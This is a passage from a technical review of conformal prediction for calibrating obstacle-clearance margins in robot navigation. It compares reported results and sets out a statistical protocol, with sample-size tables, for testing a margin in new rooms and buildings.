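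Kumar and colleagues' robot succeeded in 91.5% of its runs, compared with 87.8% for a single calibrated clearance, even though they simulated undetected glass, hidden obstacles and errors in the robot's position. However, they don't report holding out a whole map for testing, and they rescaled the network's inputs separately for each map, which requires data from that map. They also found that the chosen clearance tended to shrink in clutter. A smaller clearance keeps narrow passages open, but it could be dangerous in a new building where clutter causes larger perception errors.

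CoSMO's 90.7% coverage, which looks like the strongest result for real rooms, comes mostly from its update rule. CoSMO uses the adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès, which pulls long-run coverage towards the target in any scene as long as feedback arrives. The feedback came from another detector, Grounding-DINO, so the figure measures agreement with that detector, not with human labels. CoSMO's safety guarantee also assumes that the robot has already detected every obstacle and that the correct label is on its list, which starts empty.

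Conformal prediction for labelling whole images has also been tested for navigation, though not indoors. In *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception*, Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu (2026) calibrated hazard maps on two benchmarks derived from satellite data. They report covering up to six times as much of the hazardous area as the comparison methods, and say their method remains robust under distribution shift. A view from above has few of the hidden surfaces and partial views that a robot encounters among furniture.

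### When a calibration did not carry over

Tests outside obstacle detection show how poorly a calibration can carry over. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) examined models that estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from images. The researchers used 1,000 synthetic images to calibrate error margins that would cover the true value 90% of the time. The margins were about the right size for new synthetic images, but for real images they would have had to be 1.2 to 13 times as large to reach 90% coverage.

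The most precise models needed the largest increases. Some others needed little, but only because their margins were already too wide to be informative. A margin can therefore carry over because the model's errors stay the same or because the margin was wide to begin with. The Go1's 0.73 m margin may have succeeded partly because it was so wide.

Staircases caused a similar problem for a ground robot. In *ELLIPSE*, Dong, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained a network to use lidar scans to predict the next points on a robot's path, along with a region that should contain each true point. The regions contained the true points about as often as intended on the training data but less often on test data, so the network was overconfident. The researchers corrected the regions using separate calibration data, but they state that this assumes the network's errors on those data resemble its errors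 in use.

### A test for a new building

An engineer who wants to use an old margin in a new building can test it there before the robot starts work:

1. Fix the perception model, its confidence threshold, the map software and the margin.
2. List all the rooms the robot will enter and draw the test rooms at random from the list.
3. Add extra rooms of any rare kind that is likely to cause trouble, such as rooms with glass partitions.
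4. Measure the true position of every obstacle without relying on the robot's own sensor.
5. Compute each room's nonconformity score in the same way as for the calibration rooms, and count the scores above the margin.
6. Let the robot drive through the rooms and record collisions separately.

Random selection in step 2 keeps the engineer from testing only the rooms that happen to be unlocked and tidy. Step 4 matters because a depth camera that misses a glass door would also leave it out of the ground truth, and the test would count the error as a success. The scores in step 5 reveal misdetections even when the robot avoided the object by luck, and they show how far the margin falls short. A score of 0.80 m means the margin needs to be slightly wider, whereas a score of 3 m suggests that the detector missed an object completely.

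The number of rooms depends on the claim the engineer wants to support. If a margin fails in 15% of rooms, the chance of finding no failures in 19 randomly chosen rooms is 0.85¹⁹, or 4.6%. A test of 19 rooms without a failure therefore supports a failure rate below 15% with 95% confidence. The same calculation gives 299 rooms for a rate below 1%. If some rooms do fail, the test has to be larger:

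| Failures allowed | Rooms needed for a rate below 15% | Rooms needed for a rate below 5% | Rooms needed for a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 30 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 40 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 50 | 153 | 773 |

By this standard, the Go1's three collisions would have needed 50 layouts instead of 30 to support a collision rate below 15%.

A good margin is most likely to fail the smallest test. If the true failure rate is 5%, the chance of no failures in 19 rooms is only 38%. With 50 rooms and three failures allowed, the chance of passing rises to 76%.

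The engineer has to choose a row of the table before the test begins. Suppose they plan for 19 rooms, find one failure and then add 11 more rooms to try to meet the 30-room standard. A margin that fails in 15% of rooms would then have two chances to pass, and its probability of passing would rise from less than 5% to about 7%.

If the margin fails the test, the engineer can set a new one using the scores from the same rooms. The engineer then needs different rooms to test the new margin, because it was chosen to fit the scores from the first set.

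### Separate results for each kind of room

Testing extra rooms of a rare kind distorts the overall failure rate unless the engineer corrects for them. Suppose 5% of a building's rooms have glass partitions. A random sample of 60 rooms would contain only three of these on average, too few to estimate their failure rate reliably, so the engineer tests 20 glass rooms and 60 others. The margin fails in eight of the glass rooms and three of the others. The raw failure rate is 11 out of 80, or about 14%, but weighting each kind by its real share gives 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 5%, or about 7%. The 40% failure rate in glass rooms is more useful than either average for deciding where the robot may go.

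Separate results for each kind of room also remain useful when the mix of rooms changes. An engineer who knows the failure rate for each kind can calculate the expected average for any mix, as long as the rooms of each kind stay the same. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested an image classifier in 100 test environments that combined 26 kinds of data in different proportions. Standard conformal prediction fell short of its coverage target in some of them. Using the threshold for the worst kind everywhere met the target in all 100, but coverage was far higher than necessary.

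These results require more labelled rooms. To support a failure rate below 15% for one kind of room, the engineer needs 19 rooms of that kind without a failure. With ten kinds, the engineer would have ten chances to approve a bad margin by luck. Keeping the overall risk of doing so at 5% takes 33 rooms of each kind without a failure, or 330 in total.

### Holding out whole buildings

A company that plans to use its robots in many buildings needs to know how well a margin carries over from one building to the next. Suppose it has labelled 40 rooms in each of ten buildings. If it calibrates on 300 of the 400 rooms, chosen at random, and tests on the rest, nearly every test room will have the same doors, flooring and furniture as calibration rooms from the same building. The test will then measure how well the margin works in buildings that were already used for calibration.

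The company should instead calibrate on nine buildings, test on the tenth, and repeat until each building has been the test building once. Marques and Berenson likewise calibrated their method for slippery floors on data from environments other than the one where they tested it. The company should report coverage for each building, because an average can hide a building where the margin often fails.

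Ten buildings are too few to support a strong claim about the next one. As with rooms, the company would need to test 19 randomly chosen buildings and find adequate coverage in all of them to be 95% confident that the margin is inadequate in fewer than 15% of buildings.
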